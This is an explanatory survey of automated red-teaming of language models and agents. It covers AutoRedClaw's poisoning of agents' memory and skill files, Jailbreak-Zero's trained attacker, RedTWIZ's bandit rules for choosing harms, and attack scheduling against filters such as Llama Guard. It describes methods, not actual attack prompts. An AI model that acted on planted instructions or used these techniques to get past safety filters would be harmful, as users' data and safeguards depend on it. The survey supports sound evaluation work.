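Assistants such as OpenClaw keep their instructions, memories and reusable skills in files that they reload in later sessions. An attacker who gets a malicious instruction into one of these files can affect everything the agent does afterwards. *AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests the two halves of such an attack separately. In an "inject" case, a web page or document is designed to get the agent to save the malicious instruction. In a "trigger" case, the instruction is already in the file, and the test checks whether the agent acts on it.

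Each attempt here simulates a whole job. A language model writes an ordinary task for the agent, an attack, the files and working web pages that the task and attack need, and a test of whether the harm occurred. The program then checks the case for faults. For example, if the attack aims to delete a file, the file must exist beforehand, or the test would count its absence as a successful attack even though the agent hadn't deleted it.

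AutoRedClaw crosses nine harms, such as stealing passwords, with twelve attack strategies, making a grid of 108 pairs. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, it can keep many successful cases for each pair. It counts these cases and summarizes the settings and phrasings that recur. The program periodically directs the generator to favour pairs with few successes and to avoid the recurring patterns. Li and colleagues added this guidance because an unguided generator kept returning to a few pairs.

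Within the first 500 successes, the search had reached all nine harms and all twelve strategies. It had filled more than 95 of the 108 harm-strategy pairs for trigger cases but only a little over 65 for inject cases, and both numbers were still growing. A report that listed harms and strategies separately would have shown complete coverage for inject cases, even though roughly 40% of the pairs were empty.

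After 1,500 generated samples, 46.1% of the trigger cases and 20.1% of the inject cases had produced usable successes. Faulty test cases also lower these percentages, so they are not exact failure rates for the agent. Each success cost less than ten cents to generate, so a developer with a modest budget is more likely to be limited by the work of reading the results than by money.

Li and colleagues then selected 330 cases as a fixed benchmark, covering 100 of the 108 pairs with about three cases each, far too few to compare one pair with another. They used trial runs on OpenClaw with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro to decide which cases qualified. In the final evaluation, attacks on that combination succeeded 81% of the time for inject cases and 91% for trigger cases, compared with 65% and 45% for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. Some of that gap may come from the selection, since an attack that works on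 a system in a trial is likely to work on it again.

### What filled and empty cells mean

A search can fill a grid cell without finding a harmful reply, so the method with the highest coverage may not find the most problems. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) searched a grid of 625 cells with 15,000 queries per model. On GPT-5-Mini, its search filled 72% of the cells, but none of the replies passed the threshold for harm. On GPT-OSS-20B, another OpenAI model, its search filled fewer cells than a rival method (36% against 63%) but found twice as many harmful ones (146 against 73).

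Even a cell with a real break records only one successful attack, not how often attacks succeed. One cell may have broken on the first attempt and another on the twentieth, but they look the same in the final grid. Counting the attempts wouldn't fully solve this, because the search changes its attacks as it goes and tries some cells more than others. Measuring the rates would take a separate test, and 100 fresh attempts per cell would mean 15,400 attempts for the 154-cell grid.

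Empty or unbroken cells are even harder to interpret. Suppose every cell of a 100-cell grid has a 5% chance of breaking on each attempt, and the search makes 20 independent attempts per cell. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so about 36 cells would look safe despite being as weak as the rest.

The number of failures found depends on the search method as well as the number of attempts. *T-MAP* (2026) compared several methods on agents run by GPT-5-mini in five software environments, using a grid of eight harms and eight attack styles in each. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action. With 300 prompts per environment, trying new prompts broke an average of 10.0% of the cells, or combinations of harm and style. Refining each cell's prompt separately broke 15.6%, and a Rainbow-style search broke 32.5%. T-MAP's own method, which also learns from the sequence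 of tools the agent used, broke 57.8%. In the web browser environment, the Rainbow-style search broke 2 of the 64 cells and T-MAP broke 24. An evaluator using only the Rainbow-style search there would have found 22 more cells apparently safe than one using T-MAP.

The same thing can happen after a developer patches a model. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse attacks from 12 of their grids, then tested it on 300 attacks from three others. The attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. When they ran the whole search again on the patched model, the new search found successful attacks for 39% of the cells. The patched model was safer than before, but much less safe than the test with old attacks had suggested.

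Successful attacks in different cells of the grid may share a cause, as in Gray Swan's 2025 contest, so *T-MAP* also counts distinct sequences of tool use. Its method succeeded in about 37 cells per environment but found only about 22 distinct successful sequences.

Coverage also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the grid. AutoRedClaw's benchmark covers 93% of the pairs of harm and strategy. Adding the two stages and the five kinds of file as axes would make 1,080 cells, and the 300 benchmark cases that involve those files could fill at most 28% of them. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a comparison of Google's open models, adds text encoding as a third axis, which makes 252 cells. It defines the success rate as the share of stored attacks that work. This ignores empty cells, so a search that filled only ten cells, all with successful attacks, would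 score 100%.

Like any fixed list of harms, a grid can miss harms that aren't on it, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed their categories in advance. The axes of Munshi and colleagues describe how indirect a request is and how much authority the user claims, not the type of harm. Each cell's score is the highest across ten harm categories, so a map where every broken cell involves fraud would look the same as one where the broken cells cover all ten harms.

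Some researchers have tried to rely less on a fixed list of harms. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a language model propose varied attack goals before another model learns to achieve them. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) drops the grid and groups attacks by the similarity of their text, so new groups can form during the search. Either approach might find a harm that nobody listed. But differently worded attacks can target the same harm, so the number of groups does not show how many harms were found. Without a list, there is also no total from which to calculate coverage.

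## Trading coverage against variety and realism: Jailbreak-Zero

A grid search can count a cell as filled after a single attack, sometimes even a failed one. *Jailbreak-Zero*, a study by researchers at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, counts a harm category as covered only if more than 10% of the attempts succeed. The researchers also measured how varied the successful attacks were and how closely they resembled real users' messages. They then adjusted their attacking model to favour one of these qualities and measured how the others changed. Few studies measure all of this. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), 66 reported an attack success rate, but only 11 measured the diversity of the attacks and 9 the quality of their text.

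### Fixed examples and written policies

Automated red teaming usually starts from a fixed list of harmful requests, such as the 200 in the benchmark HarmBench. *Jailbreak-Zero* begins with a test of this kind. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, wrote 1,000 candidate messages for each request. Two small open models answered every candidate five times, and the researchers sent the 30 candidates that had worked best to the real target. A request counted as a success if any of the 30 worked, which happened for 99.5% of the requests with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 96% with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

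These figures don't show how often either model fails on a typical attempt. The search used 200,000 candidates and two million trial replies, and each request then had up to 30 tries on the target. Human reviewers read 475 replies that the automatic judge had called harmful and agreed that 389 (82%) were. Yet they confirmed all 199 requests the judge had marked as broken, because a request needed only one harmful reply to count.

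Jailbreak-Zero criticizes fixed lists of harmful requests because no list can contain them all, somebody has to write new examples whenever the rules change, and a developer can train a model to refuse the listed requests without making it any safer elsewhere. The paper therefore favors *policy-based evaluation*, which starts from written definitions of forbidden replies, and uses Llama Guard's fourteen categories. The attacking model receives the definition of a category, such as non-violent crimes, and chooses which crime to ask about.

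This makes the test easier to update but gives the evaluator less control within each category. Llama Guard's definition of non-violent crimes includes fraud, theft, drug production, unlicensed firearms and hacking. An attacker could pass 10% with messages about theft alone, and the whole category would count as covered. A fixed list with several requests for each crime would at least show which crimes the attacker failed on.

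*Inverting the Shield* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from written policies, but splits each policy into single prohibitions. Its program, POLARIS, turned the usage policies of nine AI companies and the prohibitions in four Chinese regulatory documents into logical rules. It linked the people, objects and actions in those rules into a network and wrote test messages from paths through it, producing 28,660 messages for about $70. Lu and colleagues report 100% coverage of the policy clauses, meaning that the program wrote at least one violating request for every clause, whether or not any model complied. This figure therefore isn't comparable with coverage in *Jailbreak-Zero*.

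Written policies, like any list of harms, can still miss risks that nobody anticipated. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, found the same limitation in 81% of 210 safety benchmarks, which test only known risks defined in advance.

### Measuring coverage, diversity and fidelity

For the policy-based tests, the researchers split a budget of 280,000 English messages equally among fourteen policies, and Gemma 3 27B wrote the 20,000 messages for each. The target, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each message five times, and Llama Guard 3 judged the replies. An attempt here is one message with its five replies, and it counts as a break only if Llama Guard 3 labels all five unsafe. To avoid counting trivial rewordings, the researchers compared the pairs of neighbouring words in successful messages and discarded any message that shared too many with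 an earlier one.

*Coverage* is the share of policies that pass the threshold:

coverage = (number of policies with a success rate above 10%) / 14.

The full formula treats each language separately, which would give 112 combinations for the eight languages that Llama supports.

*Diversity* is the number of distinct topics among the successful messages. For each policy, the researchers take up to 1,000 successes, convert each into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, and run a program that groups similar ones into clusters. Then

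diversity = average over the policies of (clusters + messages that fit no cluster).

The number of topics depends on how similar two messages must be to share a cluster. The researchers varied this setting for two of their attackers, and the same one scored higher at every setting they tried. But a policy with 150 successful messages can have at most 150 topics, so an attacker that succeeds more often can reach a higher score. The score also depends on what a message is about, so one trick applied to forged cheques and then to stolen cars might count as two topics.

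*Fidelity* measures how closely the attacks resemble real users' messages. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each next token),

where a token is a word or part of a word. If the model gives every next token a 1-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20. The researchers trained GPT-2 on user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and used it to calculate

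fidelity = average over the policies of (perplexity of real messages / perplexity of attack messages).

If real messages have a perplexity of 20 and the attacks have 40, fidelity is 0.5. Gibberish scores close to zero. However, an attack made of stock phrases could score above 1 without being realistic, because it could be easier to predict than real messages.

The choice of real messages also matters, because most ShareGPT users presumably weren't trying to make a chatbot misbehave. Kaur had a similar problem when comparing two fixed lists of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The listed requests resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The lists therefore differ from ordinary use, but they might still be close to what attackers send, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of attack traffic to check against. Similarly, high fidelity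 shows that an attack looks like an ordinary message, but not that a malicious user would send it.

*Jailbreak-Zero* recommends prioritizing fidelity when estimating how often a product would break its rules in live use. This also requires knowing how often users make harmful requests. Yu and colleagues multiply that frequency by the rate at which the model fails to refuse. Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts in one benchmark, and such requests made up about 0.05% of a sample of real use, which gives roughly one failure per 100,000 queries. More realistic attacks could improve the estimate of the failure rate, but not the estimate of how often users make such requests.

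### What realism and variety cost without training

One setting *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The settings that no other setting dominates form the *Pareto frontier*. Moving along the frontier is a *Pareto trade-off*, because a gain on one measure requires a loss on another.

The researchers first looked for trade-offs without training the attacker. To make its messages more realistic, they mixed its predictions with those of a small model trained on user messages. The probability of each next token became

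(1 − α) × attacker's probability + α × user model's probability.

With α = 0.2, a token with a 10% chance under the attacker model and a 50% chance under the user model ends up with an 18% chance. To increase variety, the researchers showed the attacker an earlier success in half the attempts and asked for a different topic. They ran the other half as usual.

| Setting, no training | Policies covered | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
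|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 9 of 14 (64.3%) | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Realism, α = 0.1 | 9 of 14 (64.3%) | 18.9% | 188.8 | 0.483 |
| Realism, α = 0.2 | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 12.6% | 175.9 | 0.498 |
| New topics | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
| New topics and α = 0.1 | 7 of 14 (50.0%) | 15.2% | 215.5 | 0.480 |

The stronger realism setting raised fidelity by only 5%, but it cut the average success rate by 40% and reduced coverage from 64.3% to 57.1%. Asking for new topics was a better trade-off, with 15% more topics and a 23% lower success rate. Using both methods together improved fidelity by about 1% but covered two fewer policies.

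### What changes when the attacker is trained

The researchers then trained the attacker with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one text in a pair over the other. The preferred message in each pair had drawn five unsafe replies out of five, and the rejected one at most three. They used 2,000 pairs for each of the nine policies that the plain attacker had already covered.

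Training raised success rates two to four times, including on policies outside the training data. The trained attacker covered 13 of the 14 policies, including at least four of the five it hadn't trained on. With more than 3,000 pairs per policy, results on those five got worse, which suggests that the attacker was learning tricks specific to the nine it had trained on.

The researchers could control the trade-offs through their choice of training pairs. To increase variety, they started with a larger pool of 3,000 or 5,000 pairs per policy and repeatedly removed one of the two most similar successful messages until 2,000 were left. To increase realism, they added 500 or 1,000 pairs in which both messages had succeeded but the preferred one had lower perplexity.

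| Training data | Policies covered | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Variety, from 3,000 | 13 of 14 | 54.9% | 216.1 | 0.441 |
| Variety, from 5,000 | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Success + 500 realism pairs | 12 of 14 | 53.5% | 173.6 | 0.520 |
| Success + 1,000 realism pairs | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
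| Variety, from 5,000, + 1,000 realism pairs | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Thirteen of 14 is 92.9%. The paper prints 12 of 14 as 85.9%, although it should be 85.7%.

Adding 1,000 realism pairs raised fidelity from 0.433 to 0.553, but reduced coverage by one policy and lowered the average success rate by about 9% in relative terms. The untrained attacker gained much less fidelity and lost much more coverage and success. But the table doesn't count the attempts needed to collect the training pairs. At a success rate of 20%, finding 5,000 successful messages for one policy would take 25,000 attempts, more than the researchers used to evaluate that policy.

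Training for success alone left the attacker with 7% fewer topics. Tava found a much larger loss of variety, though with a different measure and far more training (24 updates). In two of Tava's three runs variety rose at first, and in all three it stayed at or above three quarters of its starting level through the first nine updates. The *Jailbreak-Zero* attacker may have finished training before most of the loss could happen.

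How variety affects an attacker's success also depends on the training setup. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a training term for diversity slightly lowered success on familiar tasks but raised it on new ones. When the researchers added the same term to what had been their best setup, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that variety will reduce success as little with another attacker or target as it did in the table above.

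### Is the trained attacker Pareto optimal?

The December 2025 version of *Jailbreak-Zero* concludes that its method "achieves Pareto optimality". The published version, from July 2026, repeats the claim in its abstract but concludes only that training moves the attacker "closer to the Pareto frontier". The results support the more modest wording.

The combined setting in the last row dominates all five untrained settings. Compared with the plain attacker, it covers three more policies, more than doubles the success rate, finds 64% more topics and has higher fidelity. It doesn't dominate the attacker trained for success alone, which covers one more policy and succeeds more often. Other rows beat it on diversity or fidelity. It is a good compromise for someone who wants all three qualities, but a developer looking for weak categories would do better with one of the first two rows.

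Whether a setting is on the frontier also depends on which columns are compared. On coverage, diversity and fidelity alone, the second row dominates the first because it covers the same 13 policies with more topics and slightly more realistic messages. The first row, the attacker trained for success alone, stays on the frontier only if the average success rate is also compared, where it leads by 1.3 percentage points.

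The frontier is drawn through only six trained settings, and a different attacking model, a different mix of training data or a Rainbow-style search might beat them all. The researchers compared their method with rivals on HarmBench success rates, which don't measure diversity or fidelity. With the same number of attacker queries, it succeeded on 98% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 91% and 56.5% for two older methods. The tables also give one result per setting and don't show how much results would vary between training runs, so small gaps such as 0.436 against 0.441 could be noise. The large improvement over the untrained attacker is much harder to explain as noise.

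### What the 10% threshold hides

With fourteen policies, coverage can change only in steps of 1/14, or about 7.1 percentage points. Both of the main drops in coverage, from 64.3% to 57.1% without training and from 92.9% to 85.7% with it, are a net loss of one policy. The average success rate fell by 40% in the first case and by 9% in the second. When the researchers ran the plain attack on eight models, they got only three different coverage figures, although average success rates ranged from 19.8% to 29.9%. This is partly why they report the average success rate alongside coverage.

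A policy that fails in 9% of attempts counts as uncovered, so 1,800 successful attacks in 20,000 attempts would add nothing to coverage. A model that failed 9% of the time on all fourteen policies would score 0% and look safer than one that failed 11% of the time on one policy and never on the others, which would score 7.1%. The threshold is also the same for every harm, although a 9% failure rate is far more worrying for biological weapons than for unqualified financial advice.

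Requiring five unsafe replies out of five makes a low score even less reassuring. Suppose every message about some harm has a 60% chance of drawing an unsafe reply on each try. If the replies are independent, only 0.6⁵, or 7.8%, of the messages will draw five unsafe replies. The policy would count as uncovered even though the model gave unsafe replies most of the time.

The experiment produced enough data to avoid these problems. At a measured rate of 10%, 20,000 independent attempts give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, although similarities between the messages would widen it. With only 100 attempts per policy, whether a policy near the threshold counted as covered would often depend on chance. An evaluator could simply publish the fourteen rates, as the paper's charts do for some of the attackers.

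### A small target and an automatic judge

All the trade-off results come from attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The researchers tried the plain attacker on open models of up to 72 billion parameters, but for newer commercial models they report only HarmBench results. On that benchmark, attacks succeeded on 70.5% of requests for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the highest rate, and 14% for GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, the lowest. The researchers expect the three goals to conflict more as models become harder to break. If plain attacks worked 1% of the time instead of 21%, an attacker would have far fewer successes to learn from, and a 40% loss would be a bigger problem.

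Jailbreak-Zero did make its small target tougher by training it to refuse earlier attacks. After two rounds, the trained attacker's success rate had fallen from 48.4% to 39.4%, while the number of topics had fallen only from 321 to 306. This attacker was also retrained on fresh successes in each round. The plain attacker was not retrained, and its success rate fell from 21.1% to 13.7%. This is some evidence that variety can survive improvements to the target, at least while attacks still succeed often.

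The judge, Llama Guard 3, is another limitation. According to Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* page, it is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to classify content, so it has the same base model as the target and may share its blind spots. Human reviewers examined 140 messages that Llama Guard had counted as breaks and confirmed 118, or 84%, even though one harmful reply among the five was enough to confirm a break. If 84% of the breaks were also real for a policy with a measured success rate of 11%, the corrected rate would be about 9.3%, and the policy would no longer count as covered.

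That check didn't include messages that Llama Guard had rejected, so it can't show how many real breaks the judge missed. Wan and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 1,040 single replies, 48 of which a human had labelled as successful attacks. It missed 3 of these and wrongly flagged 20 others. Their prompt left out Llama Guard's list of harm categories, so the error rates may not apply here. Requiring five unsafe replies should reduce false alarms, but it also makes the test miss more real failures.

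Llama Guard also selected the successful messages used to train the attacker, so the attacker may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, as in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*. To rule this out, reviewers would need to check a sample from each policy for both the plain and the trained attacker. With 100 messages per policy and five replies to each, they would have to read 14,000 replies.

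## Dividing conversations among harms by past success: RedTWIZ

*Jailbreak-Zero* gave every policy the same 20,000 messages, however well the attacks were working. An evaluator with a smaller budget might prefer to adjust the split during the test and give more messages to the harms where attacks succeed. Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) at NOVA University Lisbon tried this with RedTWIZ, an automated attacker built for a 2025 contest that allowed only 200 scored conversations against each opponent. Their paper, *RedTWIZ*, compared four rules for dividing conversations among ten cybersecurity harms.

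### Four rules for choosing the next harm

Statisticians call this a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines, called *arms*, with different, unknown payout rates and has to learn which is best while playing. In red teaming, each arm can be a harm category and each play a conversation, which scores 1 for a break and 0 otherwise. Trying harms with uncertain success rates is *exploration*, and returning to the harm with the best record is *exploitation*.

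Suppose an attacker has held 24 conversations with a model and broken it in 9 of 12 about phishing, 4 of 8 about ransomware and 1 of 4 about spyware. The four rules would choose the next harm as follows.

*Equal turns*, also called round robin, ignores the record and works through the list in order. Each harm gets a third of the conversations.

*Epsilon-greedy* usually picks the harm with the highest success rate so far, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. If ε is 0.3, phishing has a 70% chance of being picked for its success rate and a 10% chance of being picked at random, or 80% in total. Ransomware and spyware each have a 10% chance.

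*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) calculates a score for each harm and picks the highest:

score = (breaks / attempts on this harm) + c × √(ln n / attempts on this harm),

where n is the total number of attempts and c controls how strongly the rule favours harms with few attempts. With c = 2, phishing scores 0.75 + 1.03 = 1.78, ransomware 0.50 + 1.26 = 1.76 and spyware 0.25 + 1.78 = 2.03. The rule picks spyware, which has the lowest success rate, because four attempts are so little evidence. With c = 1, it would pick phishing.

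*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution for each harm's true success rate. If every rate was equally likely at the start, the distribution after s breaks and f failures is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), which narrows as attempts accumulate. The rule draws a random number from each harm's distribution and picks the harm with the largest number. In this example, it would pick phishing more than 80% of the time and spyware less than 5%.

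### Ten harms and 200 conversations

RedTWIZ competed in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, which set five university teams with attack programs against five teams with coding assistants. Sahai, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* that each conversation could have up to five prompts and five replies. After the first of three tournaments, attackers said that 200 conversations were too few to learn an opponent's weaknesses, so Amazon added 200 unscored conversations per pairing before each later tournament.

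For each conversation, RedTWIZ first picks one of seven attack types. For five of those types, it then picks one of ten harms, such as phishing, ransomware or worms. It records successes with each harm separately for each attack type, so a success with worms under one type doesn't change the records for the others.

To decide how RedTWIZ should choose harms, the team tried all four rules on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used UCB to choose the attack type in every run. The table shows how each rule divided the conversations that had a harm category.

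| Rule for choosing harms | Largest share | Smallest share | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 10.3% (five harms) | 8.9% (vulnerability exploitation) | 84% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 24.2% (worms) | 2.42% (network attacks) | 87.5% |
| UCB | 11.6% (trojan horses, worms) | 8.7% (three harms) | 85% |
| Thompson sampling | 26.8% (ransomware) | 3.27% (adware) | 86.5% |

The team chose epsilon-greedy for the contest because it had the highest success rate, but its lead over equal turns could easily be due to chance. If each run had 200 conversations, as in the team's other simulations, epsilon-greedy produced 175 breaks and equal turns produced 168. That is a difference of 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.8 points. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take around 1,600 conversations per rule.

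Horal and colleagues don't print the number of conversations for each harm, but the shares allow an estimate. The epsilon-greedy shares fit a total of 124 conversations almost exactly, with 30 about worms and 3 about network attacks. The Thompson sampling shares fit 153, with 41 about ransomware and 5 about adware. The other two rules fit totals of about 126 and 138. These totals are inferred from rounded percentages, but they are plausible because two attack types don't use the harm list and could account for the remaining 47 to 76 conversations in each run. Those conversations still count towards overall success, so some of the difference in success between rules may be unrelated to how they chose harms.

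The small totals are also why UCB divided its conversations almost equally. Five attack types with ten harms each make 50 separate records, so 138 conversations average fewer than three per record. Suppose RedTWIZ has held 28 conversations with one attack type, and c is 2, the value the team used for choosing attack types. A harm with three successes in three attempts would score 3.11, and a harm with one success in two attempts would score 3.08, because the bonus for having fewer attempts nearly cancels the difference in success rate.

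Epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling concentrated their conversations more, but on different harms. Epsilon-greedy gave only 11.3% of its conversations to ransomware, and Thompson sampling gave 10.5% to worms. If one harm had been much easier to elicit than the others, both rules would probably have concentrated on it. Attacks succeeded about 85% of the time, so almost any harm would have looked promising after its first few conversations, and the difference between the two rules may have come from early luck.

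The automatic judge can also affect which harms get more conversations. If it raises more false alarms for ransomware than for adware, a rule that rewards breaks will send more conversations to ransomware. To detect malicious code, the team chose a judge that missed a quarter of real breaks, but about 88% of the breaks it reported were real. It rejected a judge that missed only 6% because the extra false alarms could have misdirected the attacks.

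### Harms with few breaks get few attempts

Three conversations are far too few to show whether the model is vulnerable to network attacks. The 95% Wilson interval for the success rate would run from 44% to 100% if all three had succeeded, and from 0% to 56% if all three had failed. The paper gives no success rates by harm for this experiment, so it doesn't show whether avoiding network attacks, as epsilon-greedy did, was justified.

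A larger budget helps, but the neglected harms still get little of it. In the earlier example, the model fails on 20% of attempts for one harm and 5% for each of nine others. Once epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.3 has found the harm with the 20% failure rate, each of the others would get about 30 of the next 1,000 conversations. On average, those conversations would produce no breaks for about two of the nine harms, so the model would look safe on them.

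The overall success rate would be about 16% with this rule and 6.5% with equal turns against the same model, so it reflects the rule as much as the model. The gap was even larger when RedTWIZ applied the four rules to attack types instead of harms. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overall success was 29% with equal turns, 57% with epsilon-greedy, 65.5% with UCB and 70.5% with Thompson sampling. These differences from equal turns are far too large to be due to chance. One attack type worked much better than the others, and Thompson sampling used it in 198 of 200 conversations. Bandit rules can clearly find more breaks when the arms differ this much, but a reader who saw only the 70.5% might think Claude was equally vulnerable to all seven attack types.

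Reporting each harm separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because the rule also biases the individual rates. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that rules which favour past success make each option's average too low in expectation. Their proof covers epsilon-greedy and a version of UCB, and they extend it to Thompson sampling. The rule tests a harm more after lucky early successes, which brings its average back down towards the true rate, but tests it less after unlucky early failures, so its average tends to stay too low.

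The effect is visible in a test with only three attempts. Suppose two harms both have a true success rate of 50%. The attacker tries each once, then uses the third attempt on whichever did better, choosing the first harm if they tie. The first harm's possible results are:

- It succeeds at first (probability 1/2), so it gets the third attempt, and its average is expected to be 75%.
- Both harms fail (probability 1/4), so it gets the third attempt, and its average is expected to be 25%.
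- It fails and the other succeeds (probability 1/4), so it gets no further attempt, and its average stays at 0%.

The expected average is 0.5 × 75% + 0.25 × 25% + 0.25 × 0%, or 43.75%, which is 6.25 points too low.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated how this bias shrinks in long experiments with UCB-type rules. The bias is worst when several arms tie for the highest success rate. With standard UCB, it is then similar in size to ordinary random error, and the ratio of bias to random error falls only as 1/√(ln T), where T is the number of attempts. Going from 200 attempts to 40,000 would reduce that ratio by only about 29%. More exploration reduces the bias further but produces fewer breaks.

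The bias can also be upward. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) points out that the result of Nie and colleagues applies to an arm and a time that are both chosen in advance. Testers who stop after a run of successes, or who single out the harm with the highest observed rate, can overstate that harm's true rate. The simplest remedy is to use the bandit to find weak areas and then measure them with a fresh set of attempts whose number doesn't depend on the results.

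Another safeguard is to set a minimum number of attempts for each harm. *CART* (2026), an automated red-teaming system, scans every risk category once before Thompson sampling starts choosing categories. This ensures that no category goes untested, but if the model fails on 5% of attempts in a category, a single attempt would miss the problem 95% of the time. An unsuccessful early attack also makes Thompson sampling less likely to choose that category again.

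### A contest that rewards breaks

In a contest scored on breaks, however, neglecting the harder harms is the right strategy. Amazon scored an attacker against each opponent as

score = attack success rate × diversity / 100,

then averaged the scores across the five opponents. A failed conversation about network attacks earned nothing, so a team that kept testing them to be thorough would have lost points to a team that moved on to worms.

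The diversity score did little to change this. It measured differences in wording between successful conversations, not how many harms they covered. In the first two tournaments, every diversity score was above 85 out of 100.

The contest as a whole also shifted towards easier breaks. An attacker could score a break by getting the assistant to write code with a security flaw or to help with a cyberattack. Breaks involving help with an attack fell from 587 in the first tournament to 237 in the second and 178 in the third, while those involving flawed code rose from 967 to 1,378 and then fell to 1,039. The scoring procedure may explain part of the shift, because experts looked for help with attacks only in conversations where an automatic tool had found no flawed code. But Sahai and colleagues also found that flawed code became much easier to elicit than help with an attack, and that teams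 on both sides concentrated on it.

It is unclear whether choosing harms by past success helped RedTWIZ in the contest. The team came second among the five attackers in the second tournament, with a score of 34.93. It introduced the rule in the third tournament and came last, with 12.29. Horal and colleagues attribute the decline to more resilient opponents, although the top attacker's score rose from 36.43 to 55.86 over the same period. The team had also changed its attacks, so the decline doesn't show that the rule was harmful. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), RedTWIZ still finished as a runner-up in the finals, where expert judges helped choose the winners.

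Organizers who want broader coverage can change what earns points. Gray Swan's 2025 contest counted each behaviour only once per model on its main leaderboards, so a bandit designed for that contest would earn no more points by returning to a behaviour it had already broken. Amazon's *Call for Proposals* for the second year of its challenge adds scores for how human-like an attacker's simulated user is and how useful the resulting applications are, but neither score rewards covering more harms. An evaluator who wants accurate failure rates or new kinds of failure also needs to reward something other than breaks.

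### Choosing attacks for a fixed set of harms

A bandit can also choose how to attack while the evaluator decides which harms to test. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) trained a separate attacker for each of ten styles, such as role play and slang, and used a bandit to choose among them. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the UCB version succeeded on 29.8% of harmful requests with one attempt and 93.3% with ten. Atoxia, an earlier method, did better with one attempt (48.2%) but worse with ten (82.4%), so the benefit of exploration appeared only with a larger budget. Any reply without a listed refusal phrase counted as a success, which is a generous standard.

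Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the styles a bandit favors can reveal a model's weaknesses. But in the RedTWIZ experiment, two rules favored different harms on the same model, so a pattern seen in one short run would need to recur in other runs before it counted as good evidence of a weakness.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) examines how much it helps to use information from past tests and from the current test. The researchers took a fixed library of 30 attacks and tried up to five of them on each of 100 harmful requests, stopping at the first success. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Google's Gemma-4-26B and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as well as GPT-5.2 with three added defences.

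One scheduler ranked the attacks by their success rates on 50 other requests. Another used Thompson sampling and started with those rates, giving them the weight of five earlier attempts and updating them only between requests. A third combined live feedback with a ranking by GPT-4o, which considered past success rates and descriptions of the attacks and the target. The researchers also ran versions without the past success rates. The table shows the share of requests broken on GPT-5.2, with and without Llama Guard as an added filter.

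| Information used to order attacks | No added defence: first attempt | No added defence: within five | Llama Guard: first attempt | Llama Guard: within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 5% | 19% | – | – |
| Past success rates | 36% | 77% | 3% | 19% |
| Live feedback | 40% | 64% | – | – |
| Past rates and live feedback | 43.2% | 77.6% | 5.4% | 25.4% |
| Past rates, live feedback and GPT-4o's ranking | 44% | 79.8% | 14% | 34.6% |

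Without an added defence, past success rates were very useful. Live feedback could replace much of that information, but adding it to the past rates raised success within five attempts by only 0.6 points. On the other two models, adding live feedback reduced first-attempt success, from 92% to 86.2% on DeepSeek and from 59% to 49.8% on Gemma. The past rates already identified strong attacks for those models, and Thompson sampling's random draws sometimes put a weaker attack first.

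Past success rates were much less useful once the researchers added Llama Guard, because different attacks then worked best, and the attack with the best past record dropped out of the top ten. Live feedback raised the success rate within five attempts from 19% to 25.4%, but the gain is uncertain because this scheduler's results varied by 7 points depending on the order of the requests. Adding GPT-4o's ranking made a larger difference. That ranking used about 11,900 tokens per request without an added defence, nearly five times as many as the attacks themselves, although the scheduler could reuse about 90% of its input from a cache.

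This design can't leave a request undertested just because similar earlier requests were hard to break. Testing of a request stops at the first success, so requests that resist attack get the most attempts. But the overall success rate depends on the scheduler. With Llama Guard in place, the same model failed on 19% of requests under one scheduler and 34.6% under another. An evaluator comparing two models would need to use the same attacks, past success rates and scheduling rule for both. Even then, the comparison could be unfair if the past rates predicted one model's weaknesses better than the other's.

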